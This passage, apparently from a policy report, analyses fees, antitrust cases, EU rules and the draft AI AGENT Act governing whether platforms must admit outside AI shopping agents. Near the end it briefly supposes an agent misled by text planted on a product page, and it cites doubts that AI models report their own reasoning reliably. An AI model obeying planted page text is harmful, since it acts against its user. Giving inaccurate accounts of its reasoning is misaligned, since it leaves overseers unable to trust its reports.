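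The rewrite has gone slowly. Short of money, the Bureau had planned to issue a quick interim rule, but it returned to the ordinary process in January 2026 after receiving $145 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026). By June it intended to let banks charge once they had answered a certain number of requests for free, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026). It sent a proposal to the White House for review on August 6 but did not publish the text.

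The proposal was still under review in October, according to Bloom Credit's *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026). These reviews normally take up to 90 days, which would have ended in early November, but they can run longer. The public then usually gets 60 days to comment, so a final rule is very unlikely before 2027. Even a final rule may not settle the matter. *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reports that experts expect either the banks or the apps to sue over the fees. The appeals over the 2024 rule have been on hold since March. Two New York bills would prohibit fees in the state, but both were still in committee in October.

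### What a fee per request can do

JPMorganChase now says its average price is a quarter of a cent per request. If aggregators paid that for 1.89 billion requests a month, the bank would collect about $57 million a year, far less than the hundreds of millions it first wanted. The bank also estimates that it has spent hundreds of millions building and securing its data-sharing channels, which would take years to recover at that rate. But this is the bank's own estimate, and the bank would need some of the same security for its own app anyway.

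If each request cost JPMorgan a tenth of a cent to answer and the bank charged exactly that, it would collect $1.89 million a month on 1.89 billion requests and break even. JPMorgan says 25 million of its customers share data with apps, so the bank receives roughly 76 requests per customer per month. A budgeting app would pay the bank less than 8 cents a month for each customer.

Now suppose the bank charges 5 cents. The bank's costs haven't changed, but the app owes about $3.80 a month per customer. If the app sells for $3 a month, it loses money on everyone who banks there. The app would stop serving the bank's customers, so the bank might collect very little from the fee, but it would have removed a competitor to its own budgeting tool.

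The app could lower its bill by requesting data less often. Customers start only about ten of the 76 requests, and those ten would cost 50 cents. Banks argue that charging for access encourages companies to make fewer requests. PNC, another large bank, told the Bureau that when access is free and unlimited, outside companies have little reason to limit how much data they take or how often. Prochaska said that companies became "more judicious" once JPMorgan announced that it would charge. The Financial Technology Association, which represents the apps, replied that customers also increase the volume by checking their apps frequently.

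PNC makes a good argument for some limit, but a cap on free requests would also discourage waste. The Bureau's reported plan combines the two, and its effect would depend on whether the Bureau sets the allowance per customer or per company. An allowance of 40 free requests per customer per month would cover the ten that a typical customer starts and one background check a day. An allowance per company would help a startup with its own connection to the bank. It might not help a startup that connects through Plaid, because Plaid makes requests for thousands of apps and would use up its allowance almost at once.

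JPMorgan says that the number of connected apps has grown by 80%, to more than 20,000, since it introduced the agreements. This is decent evidence that low fees haven't stopped new apps from connecting. It doesn't show that fees help, because the number had already risen from 5,000 to 11,000 in the two years to late 2025. It also doesn't show what effect the original price sheets would have had. Alex Rampell, a fintech investor, warned that people would make fewer transfers if it cost $10 to move $100 to a trading app. At a quarter of a cent per request, $10 pays for 4,000 requests, so his example doesn't fit the fees JPMorgan ended up charging.

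### What an agent costs a retailer

If a person opens ten pages to order the printer cartridge, an agent would open 200, based on the 20-fold difference that platforms report. At JPMorgan's price, those 200 requests would cost 50 cents on a $34 order. The true cost is likely lower, because a product page is probably cheaper to serve than a bank record.

An agent that waits for a price to fall can cost the retailer more than one that buys immediately. If it checks the price of a cartridge once an hour, it makes about 720 requests a month and may never place an order. The retailer could charge for frequent checks, or it could offer to notify the agent when the price changes, which would make most of the checks unnecessary.

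The retailer also has to check that the agent is genuine and that the customer sent it, and handle refunds when the agent buys the wrong thing. These costs vary a lot between agents, since some models make far more mistakes than others. Charging each agent's maker for the disputed orders its agent causes would be fairer than spreading the cost over every agent.

Agents also cost the retailer money from ads and impulse purchases, which is lost income rather than an expense of serving the agent. Suppose that when customers shop for a cartridge by hand, the retailer usually earns $1.50 from the ads each one sees and another $1 from the printer paper that some add on impulse. An agent that goes straight to the cartridge costs the retailer that $2.50, five times the 50 cents for traffic.

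The figures are invented, but Amazon's ad business is so large that Jassy, its chief executive, is probably thinking of lost ad income as well as server bills when he asks outside agents for something in return. Amazon would still lose less than the usual ad income on all the orders agents place, because some of those customers wouldn't have bought anything by hand, and an order that an agent brings from another shop is a gain.

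### Whether platforms should be paid for lost income

A retailer can argue that ads help pay for low prices, customer reviews and fast delivery. If agents skip the ads, people who shop without an agent pay for services that everyone uses. The agent's maker may also earn money from the same order, as Meta plans to do with Muse. JPMorgan similarly complains that aggregators charge their clients several times what they pay the bank. It calls free access "a government-protected subsidy for data middlemen".

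Todd Zywicki, a law professor who once led a Bureau task force on consumer finance law, thinks banks should bear the cost of sharing customer data. He told The Center Square that banks already collect the data, keep it secure and must give it to customers for free, so sharing it with an app the customer has chosen adds relatively little cost. He also expects apps to pass any fees on to consumers. His argument is a good response to concerns about high server costs, but it doesn't address the income a platform loses when customers find something cheaper.

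Companies aren't normally entitled to that income. If a budgeting app shows a customer a cheaper loan, the customer's bank loses interest payments, but few people would say the app owes the bank the difference. Compensation could also cancel the benefit of competition. Suppose the retailer's search results lead customers to a $40 cartridge, and an agent finds an equally good one in the same shop for $34. The customer saves $6 and the retailer earns up to $6 less. If the agent's maker had to pay the retailer $6, it would need to charge the customer $6, leaving the customer no better off.

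The argument about shared services is harder to dismiss. If most customers used agents, ad revenue might no longer cover reviews and delivery, and the retailer would have to find the money elsewhere. But it could raise its prices slightly or charge everyone for delivery. Either would apply equally to people who shop by hand, use the retailer's own agent or use an outside one. A fee on outside agents alone would make them more expensive than the retailer's agent, even if both skipped the same ads.

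### How the price affects small agent makers

A hypothetical startup has an agent with 10,000 users. Each user places two $34 orders a month, and each order takes 200 requests. The startup therefore handles $680,000 of sales and makes 4 million requests a month.

**Free access** suits the startup best, since it pays nothing and doesn't have to negotiate. But the retailer gets no income from the interface, so it has little reason to maintain it well, as was the case with many European banks. The startup also has little reason to reduce its requests.

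**A commission on sales** costs the startup nothing until its users buy something, which helps if it has little money. But the commission depends on the price of the goods, not the cost of serving the agent. If the retailer took 5%, the startup would owe $34,000 a month. The retailer would receive $1.70 for a cartridge and $20 for a $400 printer, although the two orders take about the same work.

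Platforms and sellers can also pay commissions to the companies that make agents. Amazon has long paid websites that send it buyers, and under Meta's plan for Muse, sellers would pay Meta. A startup that accepted the conflict of interest could fund itself this way without charging users, but a large agent maker could probably demand a higher rate.

**Negotiated prices** depend on what each side would lose without a deal. Amazon might make concessions to reach Muse's millions of users, but it has little reason to bargain with a company that has 10,000. Martin Kleinbard, a former official at the Bureau, told American Banker that one-off deals like JPMorgan's with Plaid reflect "idiosyncratic market power dynamics" and not general principles about who should be paid for what. A company that small could connect through an intermediary that bargains for many small companies, as Plaid does. Such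 an intermediary can protect them, as Plaid did by deciding to absorb JPMorgan's fees, but they then depend on Plaid's prices as well as the bank's.

A cost-based fee of a quarter of a cent per request would come to $10,000 a month, or $1 per user. The startup could cover that with a modest subscription and reduce it by having its agent make fewer requests. Fixed charges would be a bigger problem. A connection fee of $100,000 a year would add 83 cents per user per month for the startup, but less than a tenth of a cent for an agent with 10 million users.

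Somebody would have to check the retailer's figures, because the retailer knows its costs better than anyone else and gains by overstating them. Jim McCarthy, a founding member of the Bureau's staff, supports "pricing the work, not the bytes". He would keep basic data free but let banks charge a reasonable, published fee, on the same terms for everyone, for work such as validating information. A retailer could similarly let agents look up past orders and prices for free within a limit, and charge for heavier use. The startup would get almost everything it gets from free access, but Amazon is unlikely to offer this voluntarily, because it would receive nothing for the ads that agents skip.

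## When refusing access breaks competition law

If a retailer won't admit outside agents on terms their makers can afford, those makers might turn to competition law. But companies in both the United States and the EU are usually allowed to refuse to deal with their rivals. The exceptions apply to companies with a great deal of market power, and they are much broader in the EU. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to give rival AI assistants free access to WhatsApp, which an American court would be unlikely to do.

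### Refusing to deal under American law

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies, applies only to companies that have a monopoly or are close to getting one. Courts usually look for a market share well over half. Amazon handles roughly 40% of American online retail, so Meta would have to persuade a court to define the market more narrowly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is trying to do this in its 2023 suit against Amazon, using a market of "online superstores".

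Even a monopolist can usually refuse a rival access. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a telecommunications law required Verizon to share its local phone network with competitors. A customer of one competitor alleged that Verizon filled competitors' orders badly to win customers back. The Supreme Court held that the alleged conduct did not break antitrust law. It reasoned that forced sharing could weaken companies' incentives to invest, that courts would have to act as "central planners" setting prices and terms, and that making rivals negotiate could help them collude.

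Amazon has never offered consumers' agents a way into its store, so under *Trinko* it probably doesn't have to create one for Muse. Meta could point out that the Court relied partly on the regulators who already supervised Verizon, whereas nobody supervises how Amazon treats agents. But the Court's other reasons would still apply.

*Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985) is the main exception. One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and for years it sold a joint pass with Highlands, which owned the fourth, before ending the arrangement. Highlands then offered to buy the larger company's lift tickets at full price to create its own joint pass, but the company refused. Highlands' share of the market fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for Highlands because the larger company had turned down profitable sales to hurt a smaller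 rival.

The Ninth Circuit reads this exception narrowly. In *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), it looked for three things: the company ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement, the only conceivable purpose was to give up money now for larger profits once the rival was gone, and the company already sold the same product to similar customers. Amazon's block on Muse doesn't meet the first condition, since the two companies never had an arrangement to end. Slack's limits on companies like Glean come closer to the exception, because Slack cut back access that outsiders already had. But because Slack competes with Microsoft Teams, Glean would struggle to prove that Slack has a monopoly.

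*Novell v. Microsoft* (2013) shows how hard the exception is to use, even against a monopolist that withdraws an interface. In 1994 Microsoft let Novell, which made the word processor WordPerfect, see part of the interface for Windows 95, and then withdrew it. Another federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft because Novell had not shown that the withdrawal cost Microsoft money overall, once any lost Windows sales were set against the gains for Microsoft's own word processor. In 2021 a federal judge also held that Facebook could have a general policy of keeping rival apps off its API.

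### The "no economic sense" test

In *Trinko*, the US Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to treat a refusal as lawful if it would make economic sense apart from its tendency to reduce competition. The Court did not adopt this test as a general rule, but the reasoning in *Novell* is very close to it.

For example, suppose the retailer makes $4 on each printer cartridge, plus $2.50 from ads and impulse purchases when the customer shops by hand. An agent's traffic costs the retailer 50 cents per sale, so it makes $6.50 on a sale by hand and $3.50 on a sale through an agent. If 100 customers each want to buy a cartridge through Muse, the retailer makes $350 by admitting it. If the retailer blocks Muse and 60 of them buy by hand anyway, it makes $390, so the block is immediately profitable and passes the test. If only 40 buy by hand, it makes $260 and needs another explanation for giving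 up $90, such as avoiding losses from fraud.

The test favors Amazon, because many of its customers would probably buy by hand. But an agent that goes straight to the right cartridge competes with ads as a way of finding products, and the retailer keeps its $2.50 by shutting out that competition. Treating that money as an ordinary business reason is a serious flaw in the test. The test's defenders can fairly reply that companies need a rule they can apply before they act, and that judges are bad at weighing long-term harm to competition against immediate savings.

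### Microsoft and the middle layer

*United States v. Microsoft* (2001) is more promising for agent makers. Microsoft feared that Netscape's browser and the Java programming language would let software run on any computer and make Windows less important. It used contracts to stop computer makers from removing its own browser or promoting Netscape's. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., asked whether this conduct harmed competition, whether Microsoft had a legitimate justification, and whether the harm outweighed that justification. The court ruled against most of Microsoft's restrictions.

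An AI agent threatens a retailer in a similar way, because a customer who asks Muse for a cartridge may stop caring which shop sells it. But most of Microsoft's wrongdoing interfered with Netscape's dealings with other companies, while Amazon's block leaves Muse free to shop at Walmart. Amazon would have a much weaker defense if it forbade its marketplace sellers to accept orders from Muse on their own websites.

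A US court has already applied this kind of reasoning to an AI assistant. In September 2025, after finding that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta barred it from making exclusive distribution contracts for its Gemini app, so Google can't pay phone makers to leave out rival assistants. The order doesn't give those rivals the same abilities on a phone that Gemini has.

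### What the FTC can do

The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive practices. Deception means misleading consumers about something that affects their choices, so it might cover secret blocking but not Amazon's open block on Muse.

A practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Most people can avoid the injury by ordering the cartridge by hand or going to another shop. A customer who can't use the checkout page because of a disability would have a better case.

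The same law prohibits "unfair methods of competition", which can include conduct that the Sherman Act doesn't reach. Courts in the early 1980s overturned several FTC orders that relied on this wider power, so relying on it would be risky. Only the FTC can enforce the law, so a startup that a platform has shut out can't sue under it. American competition law does little to limit platforms' discretion to block agents, which Pattison and colleagues describe as "practically unlimited".

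### The Android Auto judgment

EU law prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position, and dominance is easier to prove than monopoly is under American law. For many years the leading case on refusals was *Bronner* (1998), in which a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that the larger publisher would have to share only if, among other things, the network was indispensable, meaning the smaller paper had no actual or potential substitute. Meta's claim to access Amazon's store would fail that test too, because Muse can operate without the store.

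In February 2025 the Court eased the test in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Enel, an Italian energy company, had an app, JuicePass, that let drivers find and reserve charging stations. Google gave outside developers templates for adapting their apps, but only for media and messaging apps. It refused to make JuicePass compatible, and Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, fined it more than €102 million.

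According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), a refusal can be an abuse even if the platform is not indispensable, as long as the owner developed it for outside companies to use as well and access would make the outside app more attractive to consumers. A refusal can hinder competition even while the excluded company and its competitors keep growing.

Under the judgment, a platform owner such as Google can justify refusing access for lack of a suitable template only if creating one would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or would be technically impossible. Otherwise the owner must build the template within a reasonable time. It may charge an appropriate amount, which takes into account the outside company's needs, the cost of the work and the owner's right to benefit from it.

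Italy's highest administrative court applied the ruling in October 2025 and confirmed that Google had abused its position. It found no real justification for keeping JuicePass out through 2020 and early 2021, when sales of electric cars were growing quickly. The court also told the AGCM to recalculate the fine, because the abuse ended when Google issued the final template in April 2021, according to Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal has confirmed the AGCM's decision*.

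Under this test, a dominant retailer couldn't refuse an agent just because it had never built an API for agents. It would have to explain why building a safe API, with tokens and spending limits, was impossible. But it is unclear whether the test covers Amazon's store. Amazon built its marketplace for outside sellers and lets their software connect to it, but has never opened it to shoppers' software. A court could decide that a store open to sellers is open to third parties in general, or that Amazon opened it only to sellers.

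### The WhatsApp cases

WhatsApp's business interface fits the test much better, since Meta built it for other companies. *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, by the legal blogger escadas, argued that Meta's October 2025 ban on rival chatbots was therefore probably unlawful in itself. The AGCM had been investigating since July 2025 whether Meta gave its own assistant, Meta AI, an unfair advantage by building it into WhatsApp. It added the ban to the case in November and ordered Meta to suspend the ban in December, finding a risk of "serious and irreparable harm to competition" (AGCM, *A576*, 2025).

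The full text of the order, AGCM (2025), describes a business relationship that Meta had encouraged. Since 2022 Meta had promoted conversations with AI chatbots as part of WhatsApp's future, and at first it charged for them. The Spanish company behind the Luzia chatbot said its monthly payments to Meta rose from about $5,000 to more than $1 million in little over a year. In November 2024 Meta made these messages free. When Meta announced the ban, OpenAI offered to help pay for the infrastructure and Luzia's maker asked for an exemption for some kinds of messages, but neither succeeded.

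OpenAI's offer seems to weaken Meta's complaint that chatbots strained its systems. The facts also resemble *Aspen Skiing*, in which a company ended an established arrangement and then rejected a rival's offer to pay. A case in the United States would still probably fail, because Meta doesn't dominate messaging there. The AGCM quotes an April 2025 earnings call in which Meta described WhatsApp as "clearly not the primary messaging app" in the United States.

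The European Commission opened its own case in December 2025, at first covering the rest of the European Economic Area. In March 2026 Meta let rivals back in for a fee. The Commission concluded that the fee had much the same effect as the ban, and on June 9 it ordered Meta to restore, within five working days, the free access that rivals had before October 15, 2025. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (European Commission, 2026) sets out penalties of up to 10% of annual turnover, plus daily payments until Meta complies.

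This was an interim measure, which the Commission can impose before it has proved an abuse. To do so, it must find an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. It had used the power only once before under the current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Teresa Ribera, who is in charge of competition at the Commission, argued in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the market for AI assistants could tip towards one company before an ordinary investigation ended. She said the order would last until the investigation finishes, or June 2029 at the latest.

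Italy closed its case on June 8 (Armellini, 2026, *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*), but this was not a victory for Meta. The Italian authority lost jurisdiction because the Commission had extended its own investigation to Italy in April, according to MLex's *Italy drops Meta AI probe; EU takes over case* (2026).

Meta appealed against the Commission's order in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. In the full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them (summarized in MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). The main investigation has no deadline. The appeal could plausibly undo the order. In 2001 an EU court suspended interim measures against the data company IMS Health within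 months of the Commission imposing them, and the Commission later withdrew them.

Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* predicts that the main case will depend on whether the interface is indispensable to rivals. OpenAI would have difficulty proving this because it already had the most popular chatbot before it joined WhatsApp. A startup like the maker of Poke, an assistant that people use only through messaging apps, would find it easier. But the Android Auto judgment seems to remove the need to prove indispensability for an interface that Meta built for outsiders. Steptoe also notes that an abuse is easier to prove when a company withdraws access than when it refuses for the first time.

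That distinction limits how much the WhatsApp order can help agents like Muse. Meta had given the chatbots access and then removed it, while Amazon never gave Muse access. The order also doesn't let an outside agent operate a user's whole WhatsApp account.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) lets regulators avoid much of this argument. The Commission designates the largest platforms as gatekeepers, which must then follow a list of duties even if no one has proved an abuse.

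Article 6(7) is the most useful of these duties for makers of AI assistants. A gatekeeper that controls an operating system or virtual assistant must give outside companies free and effective access to the same hardware and software features that its own services use. It may take measures to protect the system's integrity, but they must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and the gatekeeper has to justify them. To restrict access on security grounds, Apple, for example, would have to identify a specific danger and show that a milder restriction wouldn't deal with it.

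On January 27, 2026, the Commission opened proceedings to specify what this duty requires of Google's Android. They concern how rival assistants can get equally effective access to the features that Google's own AI services, such as Gemini, use. Proceedings of this kind end in a binding list of things the company must do, but they don't accuse it of breaking the law. The Commission set itself six months to finish. Google objected that more rules could harm privacy, security and innovation.

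Letting AI agents operate apps creates a real security risk, but Google already lets Gemini operate some apps. Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act requires Google to explain why a rival agent that takes the same precautions can't do the same.

The duty doesn't help an agent order a cartridge from Amazon, because Article 6(7) covers only operating systems and virtual assistants. Amazon is also a gatekeeper, but for its marketplace and advertising business. The DMA didn't cover the WhatsApp case either. Its messaging duty opens WhatsApp to rival messaging services but, as Steptoe points out, doesn't give AI assistants access to the business interface.

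A different duty, Article 6(9), does apply to Amazon. It requires gatekeepers to give users, and outside companies the users authorize, continuous and real-time access to the data that the users provide or generate. An agent could rely on this duty to find last year's cartridge in a European customer's order history, but not to buy another one. European law therefore gives agents at Amazon something like the read-only access that most American banks have accepted, without the ability to make purchases, which Muse's users want most.

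### Germany's banks and Sofort

Bank customers in Germany once faced a ban much like the one in Amazon's terms. A payment service called Sofort let online shoppers pay by bank transfer instead of card. Shoppers entered their online banking PIN and a TAN, a code that approves a single transaction, and Sofort used them to start the transfer. The German banking associations had jointly written terms that forbade customers to enter these codes with outside services, and all the country's banks used those terms.

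The banks said the terms existed only to keep online banking safe. In a statement quoted by Out-Law, they warned that without them, outsiders could use the codes to access account data and make fraudulent payments.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, nevertheless declared the terms illegal in July 2016. It accepted that banks had a legitimate interest in security, but held that these rules were not a necessary part of "a consistent security concept" and that they impeded competitors who offered a cheaper way to pay (Bundeskartellamt, *Restriction of online payment services by German banking industry*, 2016). To justify the ban, the banks therefore had to show that their security depended on it as well as that the danger was real.

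The authority only declared the terms illegal, and it suspended immediate enforcement at the banks' request. The EU had already adopted PSD2, which would bring payment services like Sofort under regulators' supervision. A court in Düsseldorf upheld the decision in January 2019, a year after PSD2 took effect. The banks still maintained that the terms had been necessary. By then the ruling mattered mostly as a statement of principle, because PSD2 had given such services a right of access.

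The case has an important limit as a precedent for AI agents, because the German banks wrote their terms together, while Amazon wrote its terms alone. Competition law is much stricter about agreements among competitors than about one company's own policy. If the largest online retailers jointly adopted a clause that banned outside agents, the comparison would be very close. The Bundeskartellamt also only struck out a prohibition and did not make the banks build anything for Sofort, which could already access accounts with the customers' codes.

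### Should the law force platforms to deal?

Forcing a company to share its platform can discourage investment. If Amazon must admit every agent, it may spend less on improving its store, and Meta has less reason to build its own. The Court of Justice gave this concern little weight in the Android Auto case because Google had designed the platform for outside companies to use. That seems right for such platforms, since an owner that invites others in expects to profit from their presence, and one more app rarely makes the investment unprofitable.

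The harder problem is that such a rule penalizes openness. A retailer that has never admitted agents can argue that its store isn't a platform for them. Walmart, which has built a gateway for outside agents, would find that argument much harder to make if it were dominant. *Aspen Skiing* creates a similar risk, since a company that never starts an arrangement can't be liable for ending it. Regulators could reduce the problem by letting companies run limited trials and close them after giving notice. They could also apply the duty to every dominant platform, whether or not it had opened up before, as the DMA does.

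Clifford Chance's *EU's Highest Court in Android Auto* (2025) reads the judgment as creating a positive duty to develop interoperability that doesn't yet exist. That duty goes well beyond an order to stop blocking someone, and it can delay products. In June 2026 Apple blamed the DMA for delaying its new Siri AI in the EU, and the Commission rejected the accusation, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*. Apple has an obvious interest in blaming the law for a delay it chose, but the delay affects European customers whoever is responsible.

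The concern in *Trinko* about judges setting terms is well founded. In 2004 the Commission ordered Microsoft to give rivals technical information on reasonable terms, and the two sides argued about the price for years. In 2008 the Commission fined Microsoft €899 million for charging too much, which a court later reduced to €860 million.

The WhatsApp order avoids most of this difficulty by restoring terms that Meta had chosen itself. Ribera stressed that Meta didn't have to build anything new. But rivals got free access because the Commission restored the terms from early October 2025. If it had restored those from early October 2024, Luzia's maker might again be paying Meta more than $1 million a month. Old terms are a sensible stopgap, but they are a poor guide to what a fair price would be in 2029.

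Meta's strongest complaint is about free riding. It said in a statement that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). That is only partly true. When Meta stopped charging for chatbots' messages in 2024, it stopped charging all businesses for service messages, the replies they send to customers who write to them, such as an airline's answer to a passenger.

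Still, OpenAI hardly needs a subsidy, and its offer to share the costs suggests it could accept a reasonable fee. Ribera objected that Meta's fee was too high for competitors to sustain, an objection that doesn't rule out a lower one. The Android Auto judgment also allows a dominant platform to charge a fee. In its final decision, the Commission could let Meta recover the cost of carrying chatbots' messages, provided the fee doesn't keep out the startups the order is supposed to protect.

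## Admitting agents that meet a certified standard

Competition cases over access can take years. Certified access would decide in advance which agents get in, by requiring a platform to admit those that meet a set standard and letting it refuse the rest. A retailer could then turn away an agent that leaks customers' data, but couldn't reserve customers' accounts for its own agent.

Zhang and Xu have built an economic model of such a rule, and a US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, contains a version of it.

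### Investing before the bargain

In the model, a user, an agent's maker and a platform each invest before they agree on terms. In the cartridge example, the user teaches the agent which printer they own and how much to spend. The maker gets its software to work reliably with the retailer's checkout, and the retailer builds sign-in pages and fraud checks. The three then bargain over the value that automated ordering creates.

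Once an agent's maker has spent money making it work with a retailer's checkout, it can't recover that money. If the retailer can block the agent, the retailer can demand a large part of the gains, and a maker that expects this will spend less from the start. Economists call this hold-up. Users also have less reason to set up an agent that may stop working next month.

Let u, a and p stand for the investments of the user, the agent's maker and the platform. In the main example, together they create a value of

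V = 10 × u^0.20 × a^0.30 × p^0.25

so each party's investment makes the others' more productive. The agent may also cause harm, such as fraud or leaked data. Harm falls as the maker invests more:

K = 0.15 / (1 + 2a)

The parties divide the gains by the Shapley value, a formula that pays each party the average of what it adds, across every order in which the three could join. The maker receives

[2(V − K) + F + M − 2N] / 6

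Here F is what the user and the maker could achieve if the platform refused to cooperate. M is what the maker and the platform could achieve without the user's preparation, and N is what the user and the platform achieve when the user shops by hand.

The access rule changes only F. If the platform has a veto, F is zero. If users have an unconditional right to delegate, the agent can keep working without the platform's help, perhaps through a browser, and F becomes 2.5 × u^0.20 × a^0.30. Each extra dollar of F gives the maker and the user about 17 cents apiece and costs the platform 33 cents, so the maker and the user have more reason to invest.

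The maker will still spend too little on safety, because its own share rises by only 33 cents for each dollar of harm it prevents. In practice, some of the harm also falls on people outside the bargain, such as the user's relatives in a group chat.

Certification makes control depend on the harm. A regulator sets a limit, L. If K is no higher than L, the user decides whether the agent may act in the account. If K is above L, the platform decides. Because harm falls with investment, the limit works as a minimum investment:

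a ≥ (0.15 / L − 1) / 2

The best limit in the example is 0.0305, which requires the maker to invest 1.96. The maker would invest only 1.01 under a platform veto and 1.08 under an unconditional user right.

Zhang and Xu compare each rule with an ideal in which everyone invests the socially best amount. The veto loses 19.5% of the ideal value, the user right loses 17.5% and certification loses 9.5%. They chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from any real platform. Certification also performed best in 13 of the 14 variations they tried.

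The result is weaker evidence about safety than it seems, because harm is below 1% of the total value under all three rules. Nearly all the gain comes from making the maker invest almost twice as much. The model treats spending on safety and spending on better shopping as the same thing, so a maker that spends more to pass the test automatically gets a more capable agent. If a real maker had to spend the money on audits and paperwork, much of the gain would disappear. The paper partly concedes this when it says that it can't separate the two kinds of spending.

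In the example, harm is slightly lower under an unconditional user right than under a platform veto, because the maker invests a little more. The agent operates in both cases, since the three parties always reach a deal even when the platform could block it. A real retailer might use its veto to keep a bad agent out altogether, which the example doesn't capture.

The model is more useful for showing how much depends on where the standard is set. Certification beats both alternatives only for limits between 0.022 and 0.047, about a sixth of the range tested. Even at the best limit, the maker would probably not seek certification without help such as lower access fees or a subsidy. If the standard is too strict, makers stay uncertified and the platform can again veto their agents' access.

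### The cartridge order under the AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a draft of the AI AGENT Act on June 29, 2026, and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the introduced bill has four main parts: a right for users to delegate to agents, a duty on platforms to provide interfaces, duties agents owe users, and registration with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The June draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026), details the procedure, but the numbers and deadlines in the July bill may differ.

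Suppose a user wants a startup's agent to reorder the cartridge from a very large online retailer. The draft covers platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year, so a small shop could still refuse the agent. The draft also applies to social media, personal finance and AI services. ChatGPT would probably be large enough to be covered, in which case OpenAI would have to admit other companies' agents too.

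The startup must register with the FTC before its agent uses the retailer's interface. The draft lets the FTC accept self-attestation, in which the startup declares that it complies. The FTC or a recognized certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. The startup can also seek certification from an independent body. If it succeeds, the law presumes that the agent meets its duties to users unless someone shows otherwise.

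The user then authorizes the agent and can withdraw the authorization at any time. The agent may do what the user could do in the account and nothing more. If the retailer's own agent can find last year's cartridge and reorder it through a special interface, the retailer must offer rival agents a "functionally equivalent" interface. The retailer would break the law if it changed the interface in a way that unreasonably undermined outside agents, whatever its intent.

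The retailer may set reasonable limits on requests and charge for use beyond them. Its fees must be proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of giving access, and the startup can ask the FTC to review them. So the retailer probably couldn't charge for the ad revenue it loses when the agent skips ads, which is the charge Amazon seems to want most.

The agent also has duties, which users can't waive. It may not benefit at the user's expense, so it couldn't choose a $39 cartridge over an identical $34 one because the seller paid the agent's maker a commission. It may not use the order history for advertising or profiling. It must record its actions as it takes them and show the user the record on request.

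Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties to push agent makers from advertising towards subscriptions and flat fees. Meta's plan to charge sellers when Muse completes a purchase might be allowed if the fee never affected what Muse chose, but Meta would have trouble proving that.

The draft is less clear about the user's $40 limit. It would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to identify protocols for permissions that are "scope-limited and revocable". Such a protocol could pass a spending limit to the retailer, but the draft doesn't require this.

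Suppose the retailer refuses the agent because text planted on a product page misled the agent in a test. The retailer must tell the startup why and send the FTC a report, which the FTC would publish without sensitive details. The startup then has a period to fix the fault, tentatively 14 days in the June draft, and the retailer may keep the agent out in the meantime. The startup can appeal, and the FTC may order access if the refusal was arbitrary or the retailer's own information didn't support it.

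Under this procedure, Amazon would have had to name a standard that Muse failed to meet. But the draft sets no deadline for deciding appeals, and a startup may not survive a long appeal.

The draft bill also differs from Zhang and Xu's model on the most important point, which is whether certification guarantees access. Their model admits any agent that passes the standard, but certification under the bill covers only the agent's duties to its user. Each platform also sets its own privacy and security standards, provided that they follow industry practice and are reasonably necessary. A certified startup might therefore still have to pass ten different security tests to work with ten platforms. NIST could reduce the problem by writing one test, but the bill doesn't require platforms to adopt it.

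### Reactions to the bill

S. 5051 was still pending in the Senate Commerce Committee when Davis Wright Tremaine described it in July. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. Warner is the only listed sponsor of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). His earlier bill to let users appoint outside services on social media, *S. 1634* (U.S. Senate, 2025), had the support of a Republican, Josh Hawley, and another Democrat, Richard Blumenthal.

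Companies' views on outside agents are better documented than their views on the bill. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026), the press release for his whole AI package, lists supporters for three other bills but none for this one.

Small agent makers have the most to gain. Warner's summary of the package, *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026), promises that startups could compete "on equal terms" with the largest tech companies. Those companies would both gain and lose. Meta, for example, would gain access to Amazon for Muse but would have to open Facebook to Muse's rivals.

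Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, sympathizes with the bill's aims but doubts that anyone can yet carry them out. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), she points out that the law would need reliable records of what an agent did and why, and that AI models' accounts of their own reasoning aren't reliable enough. When several agents work together, investigators may be unable to trace a bad outcome to any one of them.

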